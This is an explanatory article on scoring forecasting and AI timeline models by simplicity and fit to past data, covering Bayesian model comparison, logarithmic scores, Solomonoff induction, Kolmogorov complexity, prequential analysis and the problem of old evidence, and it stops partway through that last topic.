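# Scoring forecasting and AI timeline models by simplicity and fit to the past

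## How a forecasting model is scored

A forecasting model is a rule that assigns probabilities to past and future outcomes. Its forecasts are the probabilities it assigns to things that have not happened yet. Scoring a model by its simplicity and its fit to the past lets people judge it before its forecasts can be checked. The score combines the length of the model's description and the probability the model would have given to events whose outcomes are already known into a single number. The method comes from Bayesian statistics and information theory, and in the 2020s several writers have applied it to forecasts of advanced AI.

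Long-range forecasting models need to be scored by simplicity and fit to the past because their predictions can't be checked for years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, investigated how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. The ideal study would test many methods on many questions, but each result would take at least ten years to arrive, so he turned to old forecasts. He found it hard to learn much from them. Some were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were exact but hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, two statistical sources disagreed, and one of them started counting at 15. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities, and there was seldom a naive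 baseline, such as a straight continuation of the trend, to compare their forecasts with.

A distant forecast cannot be checked yet, so people judge the model behind it by how well it fits the past. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a writer on brains and machine learning, wrote that we can best predict the future by using "simple models which best postdict the past". To postdict, or retrodict, is to use a model to derive outcomes that are already known. Cannell was thinking of a model that ties the abilities of brains and AI systems to the computation used to train them, but the rule does not depend on that model. He credited the rule to Bayes and to Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of induction defines simplicity exactly, in terms of computer programs.

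### Models, forecasts and track records

The rule "a country's population grows by 1% a year, give or take half a point" is a model. Given the 2020 census, it yields a forecast for 2050. Given the 1980 census, it yields a probability for every possible count in 1990 in the same way. A scorer can check the 1990 forecast against the actual count today, without waiting until 2050.

Scoring a model also differs from scoring a forecaster's track record, as forecasting tournaments do. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each forecaster gives probabilities on a set of questions, each answer receives a penalty once the outcome is known, and the forecaster with the lower average penalty ranks higher. One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome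 (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports scores of this kind from October 2025: 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record, and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5.

A track record requires many resolved questions, so it mostly covers short-range forecasts. According to Muehlhauser, most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large tournament, looked one to six months ahead. An earlier Tetlock study asked experts about horizons of up to 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005. Using a track record to judge long-range forecasts therefore assumes that skill at six months carries over to 25 years. A track record also measures a person's forecasts, which may come from any mixture of rules and hunches, whereas a model's score measures an explicit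 rule and anybody can recompute it. A clear advantage of track records is that forecasters committed to their answers before knowing the outcomes, unlike somebody who builds a model to explain the past.

### Prior, likelihood and bits

Bayes' theorem fixes how simplicity and fit should combine. Two quantities go in. The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a model before counting the data under discussion. The *likelihood* is the probability the model gives to the data that in fact came in. For two models $A$ and $B$ and data $D$,

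$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(D \mid B)}{P(D \mid A)}$$

The left-hand side is the *posterior odds*, the odds between the two models after taking the data into account. It equals the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods.

These products become tiny over many outcomes, so it is easier to add the base-2 logarithms of their factors. The total is measured in *bits*. A model that leads by $k$ bits has odds of $2^k$ to 1 in its favour, so a lead of 3 bits means odds of 8 to 1.

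On this scale the likelihood becomes the *logarithmic score*, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what then happened. Lower scores are better. A model scores 1 bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits if it gave 90%, 3.32 bits if it gave 10%, and 6.64 bits if it gave 1%. Waghmare and Ziegel list the score among the *strictly proper* ones, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating the probability they actually hold. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects an average penalty of 0.88 bits from stating 70%, 1.10 bits from stating 90%, and 2.00 bits from stating 99%.

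That leaves the prior, and here simplicity enters. Suppose everyone agrees on a language for writing models down, and let $L(M)$ be the number of bits it takes to write model $M$ in it. (The language must be one in which no complete description is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one stops.) A result called Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, restate, then guarantees that the numbers $2^{-L(M)}$ add up to no more than 1 over all the models. They can therefore serve as prior probabilities. A model with a 2-bit description gets a prior of 1/4, one with a 6-bit description gets 1/64, and every extra bit halves the prior. Adding the two terms gives the score:

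$$\text{score}(M) = L(M) - \log_2 P(D \mid M)$$

In words: the description length of the model, plus minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the data. The lower total wins, and the gap between two totals is the posterior odds in bits. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, arrives at the same sum from data compression, where the best hypothesis is the one that allows the shortest complete message: first the hypothesis, then the data encoded with its help. (Grünwald keeps the word "model" for a whole family of rules with the same form, such as all straight lines, and calls a single rule a "point hypothesis".)

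### Ten outcomes and two models

Suppose ten yes/no questions have resolved, nine of them yes. Model A gives yes a probability of 50% every time and takes 2 bits to describe. Model B gives yes a probability of 90% every time and takes 6 bits, because its description has to specify that number. Both models treat the questions as independent, so each model's total penalty is the sum of its penalties on the ten questions.

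Model A scores 1 bit on each of the ten outcomes, for a total of 10 bits. Model B scores 0.152 bits on each of the nine yes outcomes (1.37 bits together) and 3.32 bits on the single no, for a total of 4.69 bits.

| | Description (bits) | Data (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Model B, 6-bit description | 6 | 4.69 | 10.69 |
| Model B, 8-bit description | 8 | 4.69 | 12.69 |

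With the 6-bit description B leads by 1.31 bits, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. The same result comes out in plain probabilities. Model A gave this exact run of answers a probability of 1 in 1,024 and model B about 1 in 26, so the data favour B by a factor of about 40. The priors favour A by 16 to 1. Forty divided by sixteen is two and a half. (If A and B are the only candidates, B's probability is now about 71%. If there are others, the odds between A and B stand but say nothing about whether either is any good.)

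In the last row of the table, B takes 8 bits to describe instead of 6, and A leads by 0.69 bits, about 1.6 to 1, even though neither the models nor the data have changed. An ordinary choice about how finely to write probabilities can cause this difference. Suppose the general form of the rule takes 2 bits, as in A. If the language allows only the eleven probabilities 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, picking one takes 4 bits, rounded up, for a total of 6. If the language allows 64 values, picking one takes 6 bits, for a total of 8, and the value nearest to 90% fits these data no better. Yang and colleagues make the general point that writing a parameter down means choosing a precision, and that this choice affects the trade-off between simplicity and fit.

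Grünwald argues that the logarithmic code is the only reasonable one for the data term. He found no such code for the model term, where the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. He requires at least that the code be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise a scorer could make a favoured model win every time by abbreviating the observed sequence as "1" or, in our case, by inventing a language in which 90% is the shortest thing to write.

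With more data, the description lengths matter less. If ten more questions resolve in the same proportion, the data terms double but the description lengths stay the same, so B, with its 8-bit description, now leads by 4.62 bits, or nearly 25 to 1. Grünwald reports that for a wide variety of models, any fixed code will identify the true source given enough data. With small samples, which long-range forecasters usually have, different codes lead to different choices.

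The score includes description length because fit alone rewards memorization. A model that just lists the ten answers gives them a probability of 1, so the data add no bits to its score, but it can't predict the eleventh answer. The formula also counts 2 bits for the model's form and 10 for the list of answers, so its total is 12 bits, no better than the coin's. Grünwald treats preferring simple models on small samples as a strategy, one that is sensible even when the process behind the data is very complicated. He rejects the view that simple models are more likely to be true. Anyone who turns the score into posterior odds uses the same arithmetic but makes a stronger claim, close to the one Grünwald rejects.

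The choice of the logarithmic score also matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, a model C that gives yes 100% every time has an average Brier score of 0.1 on the ten outcomes, which is better than A's 0.25. But its logarithmic score is infinite because it gave no probability to the one no, and Bayes' theorem permanently rules out a model that gave zero probability to something that happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation, because it is the only strictly proper score that is "local" (it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened) and because it translates directly into probabilities and bits. It is the right score for comparing models, since no other score can stand in for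 the likelihood in Bayes' theorem, but it makes the result very sensitive to overconfidence about rare events.

### AI timelines

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a typical one. The institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

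Nobody can score that forecast for decades, unless AGI arrives early. The same survey also included a question that could be checked much sooner, about the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Experts expected the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, in May, the research organisation METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes. AGI timelines can't be checked that quickly, and people who use them to set policy or choose careers want to know now how far to trust them. Many timelines come from models that extend a measured trend, so those models can be scored against past data. Their predictions also differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by a group of forecasters who publish their model, notes that people disagree strongly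 about whether the growth of time horizons is itself speeding up, and that different assumptions about this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

The same group's forecasts can differ from the output of its models. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, recalls that an earlier model of theirs gave December 2028 as the date for AI that codes better than the best humans, while his own median was 2030. He had added time for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify, and he now thinks 2030 looks more right. A co-author lowered the current model's 70% probability of a similar milestone by January 2030 to 60%, because 70% felt too confident. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that the authors' overall views rest only partly on the modelling, although they judge that extrapolating trends has a better historical record than intuition alone. If 2030 turns out to be correct,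 Lifland's judgment will deserve more of the credit than his model. Similarly, if the model scored well on past data, that score would not apply to a date he had adjusted by hand.

A timeline model's score can depend heavily on how simplicity is measured. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal went through the code of one such model and estimated its length at only about 300 lines, which he considered fairly simple. At 30 characters a line and 8 bits a character, the literal description length is 72,000 bits. Ten yes/no outcomes can improve a model's score over a fair coin's by at most 10 bits. The data would hardly matter under this measure, so anyone who wants to score such models needs a less literal measure of simplicity.

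## Solomonoff's theory of simplicity as prior probability

Scoring models by simplicity requires a language for measuring description length, and different languages can rank the same models in opposite orders. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed using the most general language there is, the programs of a universal computer. In his theory, now usually called Solomonoff induction, a model has a higher prior probability if a shorter program can describe it. Nobody can carry out the calculations exactly, so the theory serves as an ideal. Its supporters argue that it also explains why preferring simple models leads to good predictions.

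### From programs to predictions

The theory covers only the task of predicting the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits so far. Ten resolved yes/no questions already have this form, but other data must first be encoded as bits. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) points out that there are many ways to encode something like the state of the stock market, and that the predictions will depend on which encoding is used.

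A Turing machine is an idealised computer that runs one fixed algorithm. A *universal* Turing machine can run any algorithm if its input begins with a code for that algorithm, much as a laptop can run any software. Solomonoff induction uses a universal machine that reads its program from left to right and writes its output the same way, never erasing anything and possibly never stopping. If a program's output begins with the ten answers we already have, the eleventh bit is its prediction of the next answer.

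Now imagine choosing each bit of the program by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is the prior $2^{-L(M)}$ from the score, with program length as the description length. To find the probability of some data $x$, add up the weights of all the programs that would have produced them:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

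Here $U$ is the universal machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, and $M(x)$ is the probability that a random program produces the data $x$. The sum counts a program only up to the bit at which the machine finishes writing $x$, so adding useless bits to the end of a program doesn't add terms to the sum. *Solomonoff prior* can mean either $M$ or the weights that go into it.

A prediction is a ratio of two such sums. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is

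$$M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

where $x1$ means the data followed by a 1. Suppose the data are ten zeros and only two programs fit them. One has 12 bits and prints zeros forever, and the other has 16 bits and prints ten zeros followed by ones. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is a zero with probability 16/17, or 94%.

The theory doesn't select the shortest program, though. Suppose another 24 programs of 16 bits also print ten zeros and then a one. The 25 programs that predict a one now have more weight together than the 12-bit program has alone, and the probability of a one rises to 25/41, or 61%. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes this as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, and a principle it credits to Epicurus: keep every explanation that is consistent with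 the data. Grünwald's method, by contrast, picks the one hypothesis with the shortest total message. (On a real universal machine infinitely many programs fit any data. Some of them also stop writing at some point, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1 and need rescaling.)

Models that involve chance fit in as well, because a program can use the coin tosses that come after it. Take a 12-bit program that copies every further bit it reads to the output. To produce ten given data bits it needs those same ten bits as input, so it adds $2^{-22}$ to the sum: $2^{-12}$ for the program and $2^{-10}$ for the data. This is the fair-coin model, with its prior multiplied by its likelihood. The same works for any rule whose probabilities a computer can calculate, so $M$ is an average of the likelihoods of all such models, weighted by their priors:

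$$M(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) emphasizes a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter showing that the two descriptions match exactly. Every universal machine corresponds to some set of weights $w_i$ over all the "effective" models (roughly, those whose probabilities a computer can approximate), and every computable set of weights corresponds to some universal machine.

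### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Regular strings have short programs. A toy language with two kinds of program can show how much a pattern shortens a program. A "print" program gives the length of a block and then the block itself. A "repeat" program also gives the number of repetitions. One bit identifies the kind of program, and the block length and number of repetitions, which each range from 1 to 32, take 5 bits each.

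| String | "Print" program (bits) | "Repeat" program (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 01010101 | 1 + 5 + 8 = 14 | 1 + 5 + 2 + 5 = 13 |
| 01 sixteen times | 1 + 5 + 32 = 38 | 1 + 5 + 2 + 5 = 13 |
| 32 coin tosses with no pattern | 1 + 5 + 32 = 38 | no saving |

For an alternating string of eight bits, a program that uses the pattern is one bit shorter than a program that spells the string out. For 32 bits it is 25 bits shorter, so it has about 34 million times the weight. Most strings have no such short program in any language. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of $n$ bits have a program that saves more than 10 bits.

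A model has a Kolmogorov complexity too, which is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The timeline model that titotal examined takes up roughly 72,000 bits as written. Its Kolmogorov complexity could be far lower, since most of those bits encode variable names, spacing and one programmer's habits. No general algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, because a search for the shortest program would have to run all the shorter candidates, some of which never finish, and no general procedure can identify those. A search can still find a short program, whose length is an upper bound on the complexity.

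The theory usually gives a model $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which depends only on the length of its shortest program. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead defines a model's weight as the probability that random bits fed to the universal machine begin with any code for that model. A model can then have a high weight because it has one short code or a huge number of longer ones. With these weights, the average above equals $M$ exactly, which takes a few lines to prove, whereas with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ the two agree only up to a constant factor.

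A drawback of Lang's weights is that they can change without limit when the machine changes. If a new universal machine requires the user to enter each model's code twice, a model whose only code had 20 bits now needs 40, and one whose only code had 100 bits needs 200, so no fixed factor converts the old weights into the new ones. Lang also thinks that no algorithm can approximate his weights from below, although this is possible for the usual weights. He concludes that the usual prior is probably the better basis for further mathematics, although he finds his own more natural.

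### The convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his predictor soon does almost as well as somebody who knows the true probabilities. Suppose a source $\mu$ with computable probabilities generates the data, and let $e_t$ be the gap at step $t$ between the true probability of a 1 and the probability according to $M$. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, gives a bound that amounts to

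$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t} e_t^{\,2}\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The left side is the expected total of the squared errors over the whole sequence, however long. The right side is approximate because the weight of $\mu$ is only roughly $2^{-K(\mu)}$. If the source has a complexity of 100 bits, the expected total can't exceed about 34.7, which is equivalent to about 139 errors of 50 percentage points or about 3,470 errors of 10 points. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

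The theorem holds because the average $M$ includes the true source $\mu$ with a fixed weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The other terms in the average are also positive, so $M$ gives any data at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives them. Taking logarithms shows that $M$'s total penalty is never more than $K(\mu)$ bits above the true source's, however many outcomes there are. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general version, in which the penalty of an average with weights $w_i$ is never more than $-\log_2 w_i$ bits above that of its $i$-th member, on any sequence. Squared errors appear in the theorem because a gap of $e$ between $M$'s probability and the true one adds at least $2e^2/\ln 2$ bits to $M$'s penalty on average. Since the total extra penalty is at most $K(\mu)$ bits, $M$ can't make large errors for long.

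The theorem guarantees very little for a short record. Twenty squared errors can't add up to more than 20, so a limit of 34.7 rules nothing out. Even for a source of only 10 bits, the limit of about 3.5 allows an error of 42 percentage points on each of the twenty outcomes. The theorem also limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. And it applies to predictions of the next outcome when all the earlier outcomes are known, whereas someone forecasting 2050 doesn't have the data from the years in between.

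### Changing the machine

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own Solomonoff prior. The *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, limits how far they can differ. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

This is because a program for $V$ also runs on $U$ if the user puts an interpreter for $V$ in front of it. The interpreter has the same length for every program.

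Whether a constant matters depends on the amount of data. Suppose the programs for the fair coin and for the rule that always gives yes a 90% probability are equally long on machine $U$, but the rule's program is 50 bits longer on machine $V$. If nine outcomes in ten are yes, the rule gains an average of 0.53 bits per outcome over the coin.

| Outcomes | Lead of the 90% rule on $U$ (bits) | Lead of the 90% rule on $V$ (bits) |
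|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.6 | −39.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 531,004 | 530,954 |

The 50 bits would make no noticeable difference with a million outcomes. With twenty, someone using $U$ gets odds of about 1,600 to 1 for the rule, while someone using $V$ gets about 700 billion to 1 against it. They don't agree on which model is ahead until the 95th outcome. Fifty bits is also a small constant, equivalent to about six characters of text.

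Sterkenburg's chapter makes the same point by considering the order of choices. If someone fixes two machines first, the difference in complexity per bit approaches zero as the sequence grows, but if the sequence comes first, they can pick two machines that make the difference as large as they like. Sterkenburg had earlier concluded that people can make any finite sequence look arbitrarily simple by choosing a suitable machine. Somebody scoring timeline models is in the second position, because they already have a short record and have yet to choose the language.

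Neth shows how the choice of machine can change predictions. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter because the machine's basic operations include switching from zeros to ones. After ten zeros, a prior based on Python makes another zero more likely, while one based on the gruesome machine may make a one more likely. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, and "all emeralds are green" is a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue" only in languages that treat green as basic.

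### The case for a simplicity prior

The argument for Solomonoff's prior starts from the claim that learning from the past requires assuming some sequences are more likely than others. Someone who considers all infinite sequences of bits equally likely will give the next bit a 50% chance of being zero, whether they have seen ten zeros or a million. Lang thinks the old sceptical arguments about induction amount to the claim that nobody could learn from the past if the world were uniformly random, which few people on either side dispute.

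Next comes the assumption that a computable process generates the data. Schmidhuber defends it in *The New AI* (2003) on the ground that otherwise we couldn't even specify the environment formally, let alone write sensible papers about it. The statistician Mark Schervish objected that nature, as far as he knew, was not limited by computability in the way statisticians are. Sterkenburg considers the assumption hard to evaluate, and Lang isn't sure that our universe is discrete and computed either. For forecasting I think it is the least troublesome step,

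 since every model that forecasters compare in practice is one a computer can run.

Supporters then say that if we don't know which program generates the data, we should treat the program's bits as coin tosses. This step produces the weights $2^{-\ell}$, but it is open to the objection about machines, because tossing coins for the bits of a Python program gives a different prior from tossing them for a gruesome one. It also assumes that whatever runs the program is universal. *Low complexity, low probability patterns* (2022) examines data from simpler kinds of machine, where complexity and probability are less closely connected. It reports a prediction accuracy of only 63% in one such case, and concludes that the argument for preferring simpler hypotheses still holds but is "somewhat weakened".

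The last step appeals to the convergence theorem. Solomonoff's predictors are biased toward simplicity, and they converge on the truth whenever the source is computable, so a bias toward simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg argues that this is circular. Solomonoff's predictors are the same as the weighted averages over all effective models, so he can restate both halves of the argument without the word "simplicity". The predictors are built on the assumption that the source is effective, and they are reliable if it is.

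The proof of convergence doesn't depend on giving simpler models larger weights. If we shuffled the weights of the million simplest models, so that some of the more complex ones got large weights and some of the simpler ones got small weights, the new average would still converge on the truth, because every model would still have a positive weight. Convergence would be slower if the true source were one of those simpler models and faster if it were one of the more complex ones, but we can't tell from the theorem which to expect.

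Every prior over infinitely many models must weakly favor simplicity. Its weights can add up to 1 only if all but finitely many of them are tiny, so it must give very little weight to every program beyond some length. But this is also true of the shuffled prior, so it can't help a forecaster choose between two fairly short models.

Defenders have replied to Sterkenburg in different ways. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by Chris Mingard and colleagues, summarises his criticism and answers that the philosophical debate is not yet settled. It also reports that when a neural network was given random parameters, the probability that it computed a given function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, as measured by a standard compression algorithm. If real data are simple in the same sense, this would help to explain why such networks generalise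 well. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks it concerns a particular bias that suits a particular kind of data, and that calling this bias an approximation to a universal one adds nothing.

He also accepts Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a later paper of his that uses statistical learning theory to defend the razor without assuming that the true hypothesis is simple. According to the 2025 work, this defence probably doesn't matter much for decisions, because "simplicity" remains vague.

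A more promising defence drops the claim about nature and treats computability as a limit on forecasters. Any method people can follow is computable, and $M$ includes all computable methods, so $M$ never falls more than a fixed number of bits behind the best of them, even if the world isn't computable. Sterkenburg suggested this defence in 2016 but had rejected it by the time of his thesis, *Universal prediction* (2018), because $M$ is not computable and so is not a method that people can follow.

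The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable pattern. For any such predictor, a program can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which the predictor gives 50% or less. The sequence is computable because a program produces it, but the predictor never does better than guessing on it.

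### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of the theory usually answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable by saying that people can approximate it. They can cap the length and running time of the programs they consider, and the result approaches the original definition as they raise the caps. Solomonoff called his prior a "gold standard" in this sense. But Özkural estimates that finding a source of 400 bits by the best general search would take about $2^{400}$ times as long as running it. Practical substitutes such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoid the search by comparing only a few models already written down.

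Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative, the *speed prior*, which favours data that a machine can produce quickly. All data that take longer than time $t$ to compute have a total probability of at most about $1/t$. The speed prior requires a stronger assumption, that a deterministic machine with limited computing time generated the data.

Critics object that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Supporters reply that every Solomonoff prior gives every other a positive weight, so their predictions almost surely converge with enough data. Neth argues that supporters can't combine this reply with their reply to uncomputability, which is that people can use approximations. An approximation that people can use must be computable, and by Putnam's argument it then gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and in that case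 nothing guarantees that their predictions will ever agree.

Neth's example of a prior with such a blind spot is the fair coin, which gives the endless sequence of zeros a probability of zero. After a million zeros, it still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being zero. Another computable prior can give that sequence a probability of one. If only zeros appear, the two priors' predictions will always differ by the same amount. Neth also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives a positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

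Supporters could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. The approximations would then agree in the long run, but only because everyone had assumed in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, and the theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. Supporters could also say that the ideal prior represents their actual beliefs and that the approximations are just tools for calculating it. Neth grants that this would solve the problem, but he doubts that a person or a machine can hold an uncomputable prior, since anything physical seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

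Sterkenburg adds that advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method until someone has argued for a particular universal machine, because every computable method counts as an approximation on some universal machine. He thinks people would do better to ask what assumptions their method makes and what kind of data those assumptions suit.

Solomonoff long considered the prior's dependence on the choice of machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. In his later writings he accepted that the choice is subjective and treated it as a way to include what a person already knows. Lang's practical advice depends on how much data there is. He thinks approximating Solomonoff induction may become useful over long periods, but the shorter the record, the more he would trust the priors that evolution has given us, which may suit our universe better.

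## When reproducing the past counts as evidence

People who build forecasting models usually know the past outcomes their models will be scored on, and anyone can build a model that matches outcomes they already know. How strongly a match supports a model depends on how we measure the match and how the builder used those outcomes.

### Three measures of fit

Suppose four yes/no questions resolved yes, yes, no, yes. A fair coin gives those answers a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits. An adjustable model gives yes the same probability $\theta$ every time but doesn't fix $\theta$ in advance. People use "fit" for three different numbers we could calculate for this model.

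The *best-fit likelihood* is the highest probability that any value of $\theta$ gives the data. Here the best value is 3/4, which gives the four answers a probability of 27/256, or 3.25 bits. By this measure the adjustable model beats the coin by 0.75 bits.

Nobody could have known to choose 3/4 before the answers came in. The *marginal likelihood* avoids this problem by averaging over all values of $\theta$, weighted by their prior. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, the average is

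$$\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{20}$$

or 4.32 bits, and now the coin is ahead by 0.32 bits. (Statisticians call the gap of about 1.1 bits between the two measures an Occam factor, and formulas such as the BIC estimate it.)

A *backtest* fits the model to data up to a past date and scores it on what came after. The first two answers were both yes, so the best-fitting value of $\theta$ is 1, which gives the next answer, a no, a probability of zero and makes the penalty infinite. A more careful backtest keeps every value of $\theta$ and reweights each by how well it fits the first two answers. The model then gives the last two answers probabilities of 25% and 60%, for a total penalty of 2.74 bits, compared with 2 bits for the coin.

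The adjustable model scores higher only on best-fit likelihood, which is also what a chart of a curve through old data points shows most directly.

### The marginal likelihood as a series of predictions

The marginal likelihood comes from an average over the whole dataset, so it doesn't look like a measure of prediction. But it equals the model's total score on a series of forecasts, each of which uses only earlier data. The probability of two outcomes is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. We can repeat this step for the third outcome given the first two, and so on to the end of the record. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

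$$\log_2 P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid M) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, M)$$

Each term on the right is the log score of a one-step-ahead prediction. The model makes that prediction by averaging over $\theta$, using Bayes' theorem to update the weights on the earlier answers. If all values of $\theta$ are equally likely at the start, the probability of another yes after $k$ yeses in $n$ answers is $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

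| Actual answer | Probability of yes beforehand | Probability of the actual answer | Penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| No | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| Yes | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.74 |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/20 and the penalties add up to 4.32 bits, as before. The backtest above uses only the last two rows. In general, a backtest that keeps updating in this way is the marginal likelihood without its first terms.

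The statistician Philip Dawid built a general approach on such forecasts and named it "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). As he explains in a later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, the approach judges a method by comparing its one-step-ahead forecasts with what happened. No observation contributes to its own forecast, so a method can't look good just because it has already seen the answer. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and predicts it from the rest, has the same advantage. But whereas each prequential forecast uses only earlier data, cross-validation can use the 2010 figure to predict the 2015 figure and vice versa, which Dawid considers an indirect form of the same bias.

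The two methods are still closely related. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) proved that the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of the cross-validation scores for every size of held-out set. In our example, we can hold out one answer in four ways, two in six ways, three in four ways, or all four at once. The average penalties per held-out answer for these four sizes are 1.133, 1.104, 1.085 and 1 bits, which add up to 4.32. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to hold out the whole dataset, since the model then has nothing to learn from.

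That last test measures only how well somebody chose the prior. Fong and Holmes show how much this can matter by comparing a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve on 100 noisy points from a straight line of slope 0.5. When the prior for the slope had a standard deviation of 1, the line's marginal likelihood was about 13 times the constant's. When they widened the standard deviation to 100, the constant's was about 7 times the line's. The wide prior treats slopes like 80 or −150 as unremarkable, so the line's early predictions were very poor. Their remedy is to train each model on some of the data before scoring starts. With 10 of the 100 points used for training, the line scored best under every prior they tried.

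A backtest does the same thing, but its result depends on where the training data end. If the four answers had come in the order no, yes, yes, yes, the marginal likelihood would still be 1/20, but the backtest on the last two answers would give 1.74 bits instead of 2.74, and the adjustable model would beat the coin.

One-step-ahead scores are also weak evidence of how well a model makes distant forecasts. To test a ten-year forecast, a backtest has to fit the model only to data up to, say, 2015 and then score its prediction for 2025. If the first ten years of a thirty-year record are used for training, the rest allows only two such tests that don't overlap.

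### The problem of old evidence

None of this arithmetic depends on when anyone learned the data. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians can't ignore the timing. Glymour (1996), in *Why I am not a Bayesian*, makes an argument that he first published in 1980. If we already know a fact $E$, its probability is 1, and it is also 1 given any hypothesis $H$ that we haven't ruled out. Bayes' theorem then gives

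$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = P(H)$$

so a known fact can't raise the probability of anything. Yet physicists count the slow shift of Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity, and astronomers had known about it well before Einstein proposed the theory.

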